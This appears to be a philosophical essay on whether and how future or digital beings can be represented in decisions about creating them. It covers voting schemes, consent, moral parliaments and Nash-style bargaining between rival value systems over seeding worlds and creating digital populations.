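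Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that decisions about the distant future affect almost nobody in the ordinary sense. Any major policy changes who has children with whom and when, so after a few centuries everyone alive owes their existence to it. On his view, if careless disposal of nuclear waste makes future lives worse but still worth living, the people who live them have no reason to wish for a different policy, since they would never have existed under it. He still thinks the careless policy is wrong, because an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. The all-affected principle then does not require giving future people a vote, but for the same reason it cannot help decide whether they should exist.

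### One million possible beings

Suppose creators can make 1,000,000 beings. They know that 999,000 would be glad to live and 1,000 would wish they had never existed, but they can't tell which are which.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The beings vote after the decision | 999,000 to 1,000 in favour if they exist, and no voters if they don't | Either choice stands |
| Every possible being has one vote | 999,000 to 1,000 in favour | Create them |
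| Every possible being has votes in proportion to its stake | Depends on how bad the 1,000 lives are | Depends on the exchange rate |
| Anyone who would regret existing has a veto | 1,000 vetoes | Create nobody |
| Only actual beings can complain | 1,000 complaints if they exist, none if they don't | Create nobody |

If the beings we create vote after the decision, they will support whatever their creators did. Tännsjö gives an example in which one policy leads to ten billion very happy people and another to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy we choose, the resulting people will be content with it.

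He then imagines seats for every *possible* person. Now the eleven billion outvote the ten billion, which seems even worse to him. Votes in proportion to stakes would reverse this result. If a person with a very happy life gets 100 votes and a person with a barely good one gets 1, the ten billion have a trillion votes and the eleven billion have eleven billion. But two trillion people with barely good lives would outvote the ten billion, which is the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö points out that this electoral system puts total utilitarianism into practice. As a total utilitarian, he has no objection in principle, but he expects many people would.

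Under the same weighting, the proposal for the million beings could pass or fail. If each bad life counts for as much as *k* good ones, there are 999,000 votes in favour and 1,000*k* against, so the proposal fails if *k* is above 999. The organisers can't hand out the votes until the two sides agree on *k*.

A veto may seem more suitable for something as personal as one's own existence. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision matters greatly to all of them, but hardly anyone thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that influence doesn't have to mean a vote, and that her interest is important enough to give her a veto.

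But the woman's refusal leaves the men free to marry other people. If even one of the million beings would regret existing, its veto would prevent all the other lives too, because the creators don't know whom to leave out. A similar veto would rule out having children on any large scale. Better tests could make the veto much less drastic by letting the creators identify the 1,000 in advance, leave them out and make the rest.

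A rule that counts only actual complaints also favours creating nobody. Beings who never exist cannot complain, so the rule gives no weight to the happy lives that the creators prevent. Anyone who accepts the rule has therefore already accepted that creating happy lives is neutral.

A stricter version counts a complaint only if the person would have been better off under another decision. Tännsjö doubts that even miserable people could meet this condition, because if their lives had been prevented, they would not have existed to be better off. Creators could then make a million miserable beings and face no valid complaint, which hardly anyone would accept.

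### Consent to being created

An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, describes a man called Jimmy who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. It is unclear whether anyone has harmed him or whether he should be able to claim damages. In the 1999 paper that the handout discusses, Shiffrin thinks the problem extends to ordinary lives, because nearly everyone suffers serious harms, such as illness, grief and the fear of death, and nobody agrees to them before being born.

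Shiffrin's best-known example is a rich man who wants to give money to people on a nearby island but can't contact them. He drops cubes of gold from a plane, each worth $5 million. One cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who keeps the gold. Unlucky is better off overall, and in some ways glad that it happened, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk. She thinks the rich man has wronged him, but that a rescuer would not have wronged him by breaking his arm to save his life while he was unconscious.

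Creating someone is more like dropping the gold, since nobody is in danger before they exist. It may also be worse in one respect, because a person who dislikes life can't give it back as easily as Unlucky could give back the gold. Shiffrin thinks that parents do something morally risky and may owe their children compensation, though she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. By her reasoning, the gladness of the 999,000 isn't consent, and even they may have a claim against their creators for any serious harms they suffer.

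The usual reply to the objection that possible beings can't consent to being created is that they can't consent to not being created either. If a lack of consent ruled out both choices, creators would have no permissible option.

Shiffrin's defenders can answer that we usually need people's consent to do things to them but not to leave them alone. A surgeon, for example, needs a patient's consent to operate but not to decline. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient exists whether or not the surgeon operates, whereas if creators make nobody, there is nobody to leave alone. Still, someone could hold that happy lives have value but that it is wrong to impose serious harm on anyone to produce that value. A total utilitarian would reject that constraint, so the consent argument is most persuasive to people who already doubt that benefits to some can justify harms to others.

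John Stuart Mill proposed a less demanding test. Magnusson (2018) quotes his view that giving life to a being is a crime against it unless the being will have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". O'Brien's objection to seeding planets relies on a similar duty. The million beings pass Mill's test easily, since each has a 99.9% chance of being glad to live. But suppose the creators check and learn that all 1,000 bad lives will come from one faulty batch. The beings in that batch now have no chance of a desirable existence, so Mill's test forbids making them. The creators could have avoided this restriction by not checking. Anyone who adopts a rule about chances should therefore also require creators to find out as much as they reasonably can.

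### Approval by design

Creators of digital minds may be able to decide what those minds think about being alive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that creators should design and treat minds so that they will probably approve of their own creation. That seems reasonable if the minds approve because their lives are good. But suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 minds are miserable and object to having been created. Their creators could change their opinions without relieving their misery. All 1,000,000 would then approve, though 1,000 of them would suffer as much as before.

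Bostrom and Shulman add that creators should try not to make a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would approve of its creation. To follow this advice, they need a measure of misery that doesn't rely on approval. If opponents of creation designed the minds for a trial, they could use the same manipulation to make contented minds that all wished they had never existed.

Creating minds that enjoy servitude could remove an important cause of moral progress. Forethought notes that people who suffered discrimination and cruelty often won better treatment by protesting, striking and building movements. Minds that enjoyed their servitude would do none of this, even if the servitude were bad for them.

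Creators can't avoid shaping what a new mind wants, because its preferences have to come from somewhere. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare creating digital minds with bringing up children. Most people accept that parents try to pass on their values through teaching and discussion. Editing eggs and sperm to give children particular dispositions would be more controversial. Teaching may be more acceptable partly because children can argue with what their parents teach them.

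Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving a version of a mind before changing it, so that the saved version could look at the effects of the change and approve or veto it. Its approval would give creators some evidence that the mind had reason to accept its new opinions. But a completely new mind has no earlier version to consult.

### Winning a vote with copies

Suppose a country of ten million people votes on whether to create another population of digital minds. Six million are against it and four million are in favour. A company that wants the project could make just over two million copies of a digital mind that supports it, and their votes would give the supporters a majority.

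Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy will have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They argue that we would make similar changes for humans. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit how many babies people could make. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies.

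Vote sharing would stop the company from gaining anything by copying. If one supporter and two million copies shared a single vote, the original result would stand. But the copies would have almost no power to protect themselves. A thousand miserable copies, for example, would together have about one two-thousandth of a vote.

The two remedies also favor different sides of the original dispute. Limiting the number of new minds would give suffering reducers part of what they want before anyone had voted on it. Vote sharing would let the population grow without limit, as the growth side would prefer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence, but they accept that there can be practical reasons to give copies less political power. A society could therefore make copies share a vote while giving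 each of them full legal protection against cruelty.

### Trustees and advocates

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested in the 1980s that future people could have representatives who act like trustees looking after an estate for unborn heirs. Andrew Dobson later proposed reserving seats in parliament for such representatives. Tännsjö objects that future people can't hold these representatives responsible for what they do. Lagerspetz adds that speaking for the unborn is not a form of participation, though it may improve decisions.

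A trustee for the million beings would also need instructions, and whoever wrote them would largely decide in advance whether she supported creating the beings. Unlike the trustee of an estate, who can assume that there will be heirs, she cannot assume that the beings will exist. If her job is to protect whoever comes to exist, she has no reason to support or oppose creating them. If it is to serve all possible beings, she will probably argue for creating these million, and then another million. If it is to prevent bad lives, she will oppose the project.

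A trustee who only protects whoever comes to exist could still do a lot of good. Shulman and Bostrom mention that prospective parents might have to set aside enough money for their children's needs before having them. Creators of digital minds could do the same. The trustee could hold the money, inspect how the minds were living, and pay to repair any faults that made them miserable. Both sides could accept this even if they disagreed about whether anyone should have created the minds.

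Another possibility is to appoint two advocates, one for the 999,000 glad beings and one for the 1,000 regretful ones. If the advocates have equal votes, each regretful being counts for as much as 999 glad ones. If engineers then reduced the number of regretful beings to one, that being would count for as much as 999,999 others. Equal votes therefore give each regretful being more weight relative to each glad one as the project gets safer, which is hard to justify on either side's view. If votes are proportional to the number of beings represented, the advocate for the 1,000 will always lose. People who think that happy lives are neutral might also object that the other advocate represents no one unless the creators go ahead.

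The advocates would be more useful if they had no votes and presented evidence to whoever makes the decision. The advocate for the 1,000 would have a reason to look for faults the builders missed, and the advocate for the 999,000 would have one to challenge exaggerated risks.

### A parliament of theories

A moral parliament gives seats to theories instead of beings. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it in a 2021 report as a thought experiment for someone unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely that person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. In one version, a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even small groups of delegates have something to bargain with.

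Suppose total utilitarians have 55 of the 100 seats and the other 45 delegates count only suffering. Under majority rule, the total utilitarians can create the million beings and ignore everyone else. Under the lottery, the project has a 55% chance of going ahead, so the expected result is about 549,000 glad beings and 550 regretful ones. Now suppose another year of tests would reduce the number of regretful beings from 1,000 to 10. Both groups would prefer a deal to run the tests and then create the beings for certain over the lottery. Total utilitarians would get 999,990 glad beings, and the other delegates would expect 10 regretful beings instead of 550.

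The deal depends on how many seats each theory has. If the suffering-focused delegates had 99 seats, they would expect only 10 regretful beings from the lottery and would gain nothing by agreeing. One person can allocate seats according to their own uncertainty, but in a society, the two sides would disagree about the allocation for the same reasons they disagree about the project. Giving every theory the same number of seats would not solve this, because a side could split its theory into ten slightly different versions, much as the company copied its voter.

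Tännsjö would rather give up on representing future people and ask existing people to vote on what is morally right. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group can be much more reliable than its members. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each voter has only a 49% chance.

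Nobody knows which of these cases applies to questions about creating new beings. The voters might share a bias, since they all exist and most are probably glad they do. Lagerspetz also notes that people with little at stake often vote from prejudice. And if there is no correct answer to whether happy lives can make up for agony, the theorem doesn't apply to that question. A jury would be more reliable on narrower questions, such as whether a company has tested its designs properly, because people can later check how often juries get them right.

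## Can the remaining disputes be split, postponed or only settled by power?

If nobody can vote on behalf of beings who do not yet exist, existing people with opposed values will have to decide about them by bargaining or fighting. Fighting here means any contest for control, from a lobbying campaign to a war.

### When there is something to divide

In the contest between ecologists and animal welfarists, each side had an even chance of winning. Tomasik also works through a version in which the ecologists have an 80% chance, so they expect 80 points from fighting and the welfarists expect 20. The possible deals are the same as before. If the welfarists get *W*, the ecologists get

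*E* = 100 − *W*²/100.

The welfarists will refuse any deal that gives them less than 20. The ecologists will refuse any deal in which *W* is above about 44.7, because *E* is then below 80. Both sides prefer every point on the curve between those limits to fighting, so they need some way to choose among those points.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is

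(*W* − 20)(*E* − 80) = (*W* − 20)(20 − *W*²/100).

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.2 | 97 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 119 |
| 40 | 84 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 0 |

The product is largest when 3*W*² − 40*W* − 2,000 = 0. The welfarists then get about 33 and the ecologists about 89, compared with 20 and 80 without a deal.

Because this rule multiplies the gains, the two sides don't need a common unit. If the ecologists scored outcomes from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, every product would double and the same deal would win. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) classes this rule as contractualist, because it rests on agreement, and contrasts it with the utilitarian rule of adding up everyone's scores. On this curve, the sum is highest when the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists 75. The ecologists would reject that deal, since they expect 80 from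 fighting.

Another rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that comes to about 33.5 and 88.8, almost the same deal as under Nash's rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses both rules and concludes that Nash's may be a good focal point, meaning an answer that each party can expect the others to pick too.

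With the straight line *E* = 100 − *W* in place of the curve, the product becomes (*W* − 20)(20 − *W*), which is zero when *W* is 20 and negative everywhere else. The best deal gives each side only what it expected from fighting, and no bargaining rule can improve on that. Once the two sides have made the easy concessions and only the wolves remain in dispute, their trade-off may be close to a straight line.

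### Why dividing the map fails

Dividing territory works for people who don't mind what others do with their share, but suffering reducers do mind. Suppose that total utilitarians share the reachable galaxies with people who count only suffering, and that every settled galaxy contains the same small amount of suffering even with good safeguards. If the utilitarians settle a fraction *f* of the galaxies, they score 100*f* and the suffering reducers score 100(1 − *f*), so the possible divisions again lie on a straight line. If the suffering reducers receive only the Milky Way and leave it empty, they prevent about one part in 20 billion of the suffering. To prevent half, they need half the galaxies, which is worth the same to them as an even chance of winning them all.

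Suffering reducers would do better to trade for influence over how the other side builds. Tomasik compares suffering subroutines to factory pollution, which the people harmed can sometimes pay the factory to reduce. Suffering reducers could offer stars and planets instead of money. Suppose they give up the 20% of galaxies they would have kept empty, and in return the builders switch to an algorithm that causes a tenth of the suffering but supports 5% fewer happy lives. Relative to filling every galaxy using the old algorithm, the number of happy lives rises from 80% to 95%, and suffering falls from 80% to 10%.

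As with a cap on suffering minds, this works only if the builders would not have adopted the safeguard anyway.

### The cost of a fight

Even on a straight line, both sides may gain by avoiding a costly contest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties dividing $100. Each can refuse to bargain and pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

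More generally, suppose that side A wins with probability *p* and that fighting costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer to fighting any division that gives A a share between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

If the ecologists and the welfarists would each lose 5 points by fighting, they expect 75 and 15 points from a fight. On the straight line, Nash's rule then gives them 80 and 20. They divide the wolves according to their chances of winning, and each side avoids the 5-point loss.

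Fearon assumes that fighting harms both sides, which may be wrong when one side wants the disputed resources to go unused. Suppose a war between total utilitarians and suffering reducers would destroy 10% of the reachable resources without causing any suffering. With even chances of winning, the utilitarians expect half of 90, or 45. The suffering reducers get 100 if they win and 10 if they lose, because a tenth of the minds can no longer exist, so they expect 55. The two numbers add up to 100, as they would under any peaceful split, so no split is better for both sides than fighting. A deal is possible only if war has effects that both sides dislike, such as suffering during the war or spending money that each would rather use for something else.

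Fearon also explains why rational parties might fight even when a deal would be better for both. Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If both parties in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy both. A party may also be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal later, and this problem becomes much worse across interstellar distances.

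Some disputes seem impossible to divide, such as whether to seed a planet. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. In principle, two kings could have alternated, but custom and domestic politics made this unthinkable. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that possible bargains exist even for indivisible issues and that the real obstacle is committing to keep them.

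Taking turns won't work for a planet if seeding it with life can't be undone. A lottery would work, but if both sides' values are linear, so that twice as much is twice as good, it gives each side only what it expected to get from fighting, plus a share of whatever fighting would have used up.

### When one side would rather not gamble

A party that dislikes risk will give something up to avoid it, much as homeowners buy insurance. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for the rest of the universe. She would much prefer a deal that guarantees her the copy to a small chance of owning every galaxy.

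People who think that value levels off are in a similar position. Suppose a growth-oriented group gets 90% of what it wants from a tenth of the galaxies. An even chance of controlling all of them gives the group an expected 50%, while a guaranteed tenth gives it 90%. If the suffering reducers keep the rest empty, they prevent 90% of the suffering and also get 90% of what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that future people should set aside a small share of resources for views that need little to be satisfied.

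Certainty is worth nothing extra to a total utilitarian or to someone who counts only suffering, because their values are linear.

### Exchange across issues

The two sides can still gain if they rank the disputes differently. Suppose the growth side values seeding wild ecosystems at 20 points and creating a vast digital population at 80. The suffering-focused side values preventing the digital population at 30 and preventing the seeding at 70, perhaps because nobody could supervise the wild worlds. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning control over both decisions.

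| Outcome | Growth side | Suffering-focused side |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects | 100 | 0 |
| Neither project | 0 | 100 |
| Seeding only | 20 | 30 |
| Digital population only | 80 | 70 |
| Fight for control | 50 | 50 |

If the growth side gives up seeding and the other side allows the digital population, the growth side gets 80 and the other side gets 70, instead of 50 each. Within each dispute taken alone, one side can still gain only if the other loses, at a constant rate.

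The surplus comes entirely from the difference in weights. If the suffering-focused side also put 20 on seeding and 80 on the digital population, the same deal would give it only 20, and it would refuse. Every possible package would then give the two sides a combined 100, the same as fighting.

Each side also has a reason to lie about its weights. If the growth side claims to value seeding at 50, it can demand a larger concession for giving it up. The negotiators could check such claims against what people have spent money on, but nobody has spent much on either project yet.

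"The growth side" may also be several groups. In this example, a biocentrist who cares only about seeding would get nothing from a deal that suits the total utilitarians well. The biocentrist could instead offer the suffering reducers a ban on the digital population in return for permission to seed 60% of the planets. At the same weights, the biocentrist gets 60 and the suffering reducers get 0.4 × 70 + 30 = 58, so both do better than with an even chance of winning. The total utilitarians would then get nothing from the digital population. Tomasik notes that with more than two parties, a deal that everyone prefers to fighting can still collapse if some of them can do better by leaving together.

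Real conflicts contain packages like these. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022. Respondents ranked possible peace deals covering eight issues, including settlements, water and access to holy sites. Each issue could stay as it was or change in a specified way, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. The researchers estimated how much each group valued each change and found that both groups, on average, preferred 55 of these deals to the status quo.

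The estimate is encouraging because these two groups have been in conflict for generations. But it predates the war that began in October 2023, and it assumes that people can weigh each issue separately and trade it against the others. Israelis who had experienced violence were less open to compromise, which suggests that a fight over new populations could destroy some of the deals it was meant to replace.

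### When both sides want everything

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect enormous gains from moral trade in general, but much smaller ones between rival views on which value grows in proportion to resources and the distant future matters as much as the near future. If the best use of a galaxy on each view is very specific, a shared use is unlikely to be much better on either view than dividing the galaxy between them.

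Some ordinary trade would still be possible. Tomasik notes that a faction that needs metal can trade its stars for the planets of a faction that needs energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some groups will want resources close to home, or soon, while others don't mind where or when they get them. These trades make growth-oriented factions better off. But for someone who wants galaxies left empty, more efficient trade among the other factions could mean more minds and more suffering.

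The timing of a bargain may matter as much as its rules. Many people today would be satisfied with health, comfort and a few other things that they soon have enough of. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that once such people are extremely rich, their remaining wants may lead them to value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. In the short Forethought essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps. If this is right, suffering reducers should bargain while most people still have wants that take few resources to satisfy.

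Wealth might also make people more generous, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. They call this weak evidence about how much people millions of times richer would give.

MacAskill nevertheless thinks the most likely way to reach a near-best future is through trade, combined with some people coming to the right moral view. He guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of the best possible. That figure reflects many obstacles besides linear values.

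### Threats

Threats could destroy the gains from trade. A party making a threat says it will do something the other party hates unless the other meets its demands, whereas in an ordinary trade it would offer something the other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the target may end up worse off than if the two had never met, whether or not it gives in.

Nash's rule doesn't prevent this, because a believable threat makes the disagreement point worse for its target. Suppose two equally strong sides are on the straight line, and each expects 50 without a deal. If a threat lowers one side's expectation to 20, Nash's rule gives that side 35 and the threatening side 65. The threatening side gains 15 points without offering anything of value.

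People who care most about suffering have a lot to lose from threats. On any view that gives bad things much more weight than good things, a civilisation that spent even a small fraction of its resources on carrying out threats could lose most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should try hard to prevent threats even if this requires sacrifices, but they are unsure whether any legal system that reliably stopped threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

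Researchers publish little about threats, because learning about them might make people more likely to use them. In a deal about new populations, the parties could at least agree to measure gains against what each would have done if the other did not exist. They would also need a way to tell a threat from a project that someone sincerely wants. For example, a total utilitarian who plans to create a huge population isn't threatening anyone, though a suffering reducer may offer concessions to make that population smaller.

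### What people will not sell

All the arithmetic so far assumes that people will give up some of one thing for enough of another. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in question, but some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify those compromises. Among the settlers, 46% said this about giving up land.

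Each person read one version of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A second version added $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. A third included no money, but Israel would formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

The money made people who merely disliked the compromise less hostile to it, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among people who held the issue sacred. A concession by the other side over its own sacred values reduced their anger, even though it brought no material benefit. Across the experiments with students, such concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. They did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so people were probably not reacting to better practical prospects.

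These were answers to hypothetical deals, and being less angry about a deal doesn't mean accepting it. Still, *What Sustains Wars* repeats the warning that trying to buy off devoted opponents could well backfire. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod think presenting a compromise differently can help.

The exchange of seeding for digital minds could therefore fail despite its calculated benefits, because suffering reducers as well as biocentrists might reject it. Some suffering reducers would consider it a bribe to be offered galaxies in return for letting a known number of minds suffer. Both groups might respond better if each publicly gave up something it held sacred. For example, biocentrists could renounce worlds with predators, and suffering reducers could renounce ever trying to stop humanity from surviving and settling some worlds of its own.

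### Might and right

Bargains of this kind favour the stronger side. In the example with seeding and a digital population, suppose the growth side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. It now expects 80 points from fighting, the same as the previous deal gave it, so it has no reason to sign. Nash's rule would also let it seed about 36% of the planets it wanted. The growth side would get about 87 points, and the suffering-focused side would get 45 instead of 70. The extra suffering would come entirely from the change in power, not from any new discovery about animals or morality.

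Tomasik accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power." He imagines a farmer who still believes in slavery. A compromise between him and everyone else would be more than 99% against slavery, because his opponents have nearly all the power. But the same rule would have protected slavery in a society where slaveholders had nearly all the power.

Power-weighting is hard to dispute as a prediction, because a strong party won't accept less than it expects to win. That doesn't make the result fair, since Nash's rule takes the disagreement point as given, however the parties reached it. The beings who will suffer have no power, so their interests count only as far as someone powerful cares about them.

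A weaker side can still have good reason to compromise. With a 20% chance of winning, the welfarists in the curved case get 33 points by bargaining, and refusing on principle would leave more animals suffering. They can accept the deal as the best available and still say that it's unjust. Compromise doesn't require them to give the ecologists' values any intrinsic weight.

People who object to power-weighting can also try to change how much power each side has before anyone bargains. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people have power, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented. They also warn that a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. Rules that protect weak parties are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will be weak.

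### Postponing, and what is left

Both sides must agree to a pause, and whether they do depends on how they expect power to shift during the wait. If the suffering-focused side expects its chance of winning to rise from 20% to 50% over a century, it will want to wait, while the growth side will want to settle now. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could grow significantly, and he would not make early compromises for small concessions. He compares this to valuing a start-up. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and by 2012 its stock market value was lower than that.

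The weaker side could promise not to use its future strength, but it would have an incentive to break that promise once it became strong. Fearon treats this problem as a classic cause of war. A pause is therefore easiest to agree on when neither side knows whom it will favour and both would lose little by waiting.

Each verdict in the table applies to one dispute taken on its own. "Neither" means that the two sides would have nothing to divide in a deal except what they save by not fighting, and that no further evidence would change what either side wants.

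| Dispute | Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding worlds, with people who value life of any kind | Splittable | Microbes satisfy them, and the microbes are unlikely to evolve into animals |
| Seeding worlds, with people who want wild animals but not their suffering | Postponable | Engineers might learn to make lasting ecosystems with little suffering, and no group can launch alone |
| Creating new worlds with predators, with people who value the hunt itself | Neither | Power decides, unless these people want something else more and don't hold predation sacred |
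| Vast digital populations, with people who think value levels off | Splittable | A small share of the galaxies gives them most of what they want, and they bargain before their wants become linear |
| Vast digital populations, with total utilitarians, before anyone can test for suffering | Postponable | The pause has an end date and a question that tests could answer, and humanity is safe while it waits |
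| Vast digital populations, between total utilitarians and people who count only suffering, with the best safeguards in place | Neither | Power decides, unless the two sides weigh another dispute differently |
| How fast to expand | Postponable | Somebody controls the launches, neither side expects to lose much power by waiting, and people who hope to see other stars themselves get something in return |
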